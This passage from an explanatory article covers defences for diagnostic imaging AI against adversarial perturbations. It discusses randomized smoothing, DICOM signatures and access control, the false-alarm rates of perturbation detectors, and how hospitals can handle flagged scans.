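More noise gives a larger radius for the same share of votes, but it also hides faint findings. Even σ = 0.25 is about 64 grey levels. A model that was not trained on such noise will often fail on it, so developers usually either train it on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it, and only the denoiser avoids retraining the diagnostic model.

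The guarantee also ensures only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the smoothed system misses a pneumothorax on a clean X-ray, a large radius means it will keep missing it on similar images.

### Signing the file and limiting access

A digital signature can detect tampering without examining the model. Software computes a hash of the image, a short code that depends on every pixel, and encrypts it with a private key. The recipient decrypts this hash with the matching public key and compares it with a new hash of the received image. Changing one pixel by one grey level produces a different hash, so making a perturbation smaller or better disguised does not help an attacker avoid detection.

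The security rules in DICOM (2026) let the technician or doctor who approves an image request such a signature. For the life of the file, the signature can be used to check that the pixels are the ones that person saw. Another DICOM profile requires software to protect stored images from tampering and to check signatures wherever possible. A separate profile requires systems that store and forward images to preserve the values they receive bit for bit, since even a harmless conversion would break the signature.

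The approval profile still permits MD5 and SHA-1, old hash functions for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. Hospitals should choose the SHA-2 functions, which the profile also permits. A proposed supplement to DICOM would add profiles with newer algorithms, but a product that supports only the new profiles could not check signatures on older scans.

Signing protects images on the hospital network and in the archive, but it doesn't stop every attack described earlier. It can't reveal a pattern on a lens or glass slide, because the perturbation is already in the image when someone signs it. A clinic that wants to deceive an insurer can sign its own altered scan. A signature made inside the scanner, with a key that clinic staff can't use, would make this harder. Software must also check the signature before the image is resized or converted to 8 bits, and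 the computer that makes these changes needs its own protection.

Access control limits who can replace a file. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) give joint advice in *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025). AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* lists measures such as encryption, firewalls, security updates, disabled ports and a list of permitted applications. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine* adds that departments using AI should monitor for adversarial threats.

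Four of the white paper's authors presented the advice at SIIM's 2026 meeting, where one warned against loading files from USB drives and discs without checking them carefully. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), the main concerns were ransomware and stolen data, but the controls that keep out ransomware also make it harder to plant a perturbed scan.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) council approved a separate document on AI at its 2026 annual meeting, according to the ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends encrypting data in storage and in transit, restricting AI systems to approved networks, devices and users, keeping auditable logs, and using multifactor login where feasible. It doesn't mention adversarial examples, and it is professional guidance,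 not a legal standard.

### How many alarms would be false?

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 scans a year through Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector, and it performs as well there as in their tests.

| Share of scans attacked | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 948 of 1,000 | 2,970 | 24% |
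| 1 in 1,000 | 95 of 100 | 2,997 | 3.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 or 10 of 10 | 3,000 | 0.3% |

In the last row, staff would investigate about eight alarms a day to find one real attack every five or six weeks. At five minutes each, the false alarms would take 250 hours a year. For half the alarms to be real at that attack rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean scan in 10,500.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. Requiring two detectors to agree would cut false alarms from 3,000 to 90 if the detectors' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because an unusual scan, such as one with a metal implant, could set off both.

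Even a detector with an AUC of 0.9997, like the random forest of Ma and colleagues on chest X-rays, could flag 3% of clean images when set to catch more than 99% of attacks. Their X-ray test set was also too small to show whether the false alarm rate was low enough for a hospital. It held at most 1,677 clean images, and even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as about 0.18%, or 180 false alarms in 100,000 scans.

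### What to do with a flagged image

Because most alarms will be false, a flag shouldn't delay the patient's diagnosis or automatically lead to another scan, which may involve more radiation. The hospital should withhold the model's answer and have a radiologist read the image without it. The American College of Radiology recommends that only people who can interpret the images unaided use an AI model's output, and advises against storing that output permanently until a doctor has incorporated it into the report.

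Radiologists are there to read the anatomy rather than look for noise. Joel and colleagues cite earlier work on chest X-rays and retinal photographs in which software far outperformed human specialists at detecting perturbations. If the software flags an image, technical staff can check the file's signature and compare the file pixel by pixel with the copy on the scanner or in a backup. If the files match and the scanner is sound, the alarm was probably false and the case can be closed.

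If the image differs from the original without an innocent explanation such as compression, staff should restore the original and run the model on it. They should also keep the altered file and the access logs, and check other images that came by the same route. An insurer can't easily inspect the clinic's scanner, so it should ask for the original file and have an independent doctor read it before deciding whether to pay.
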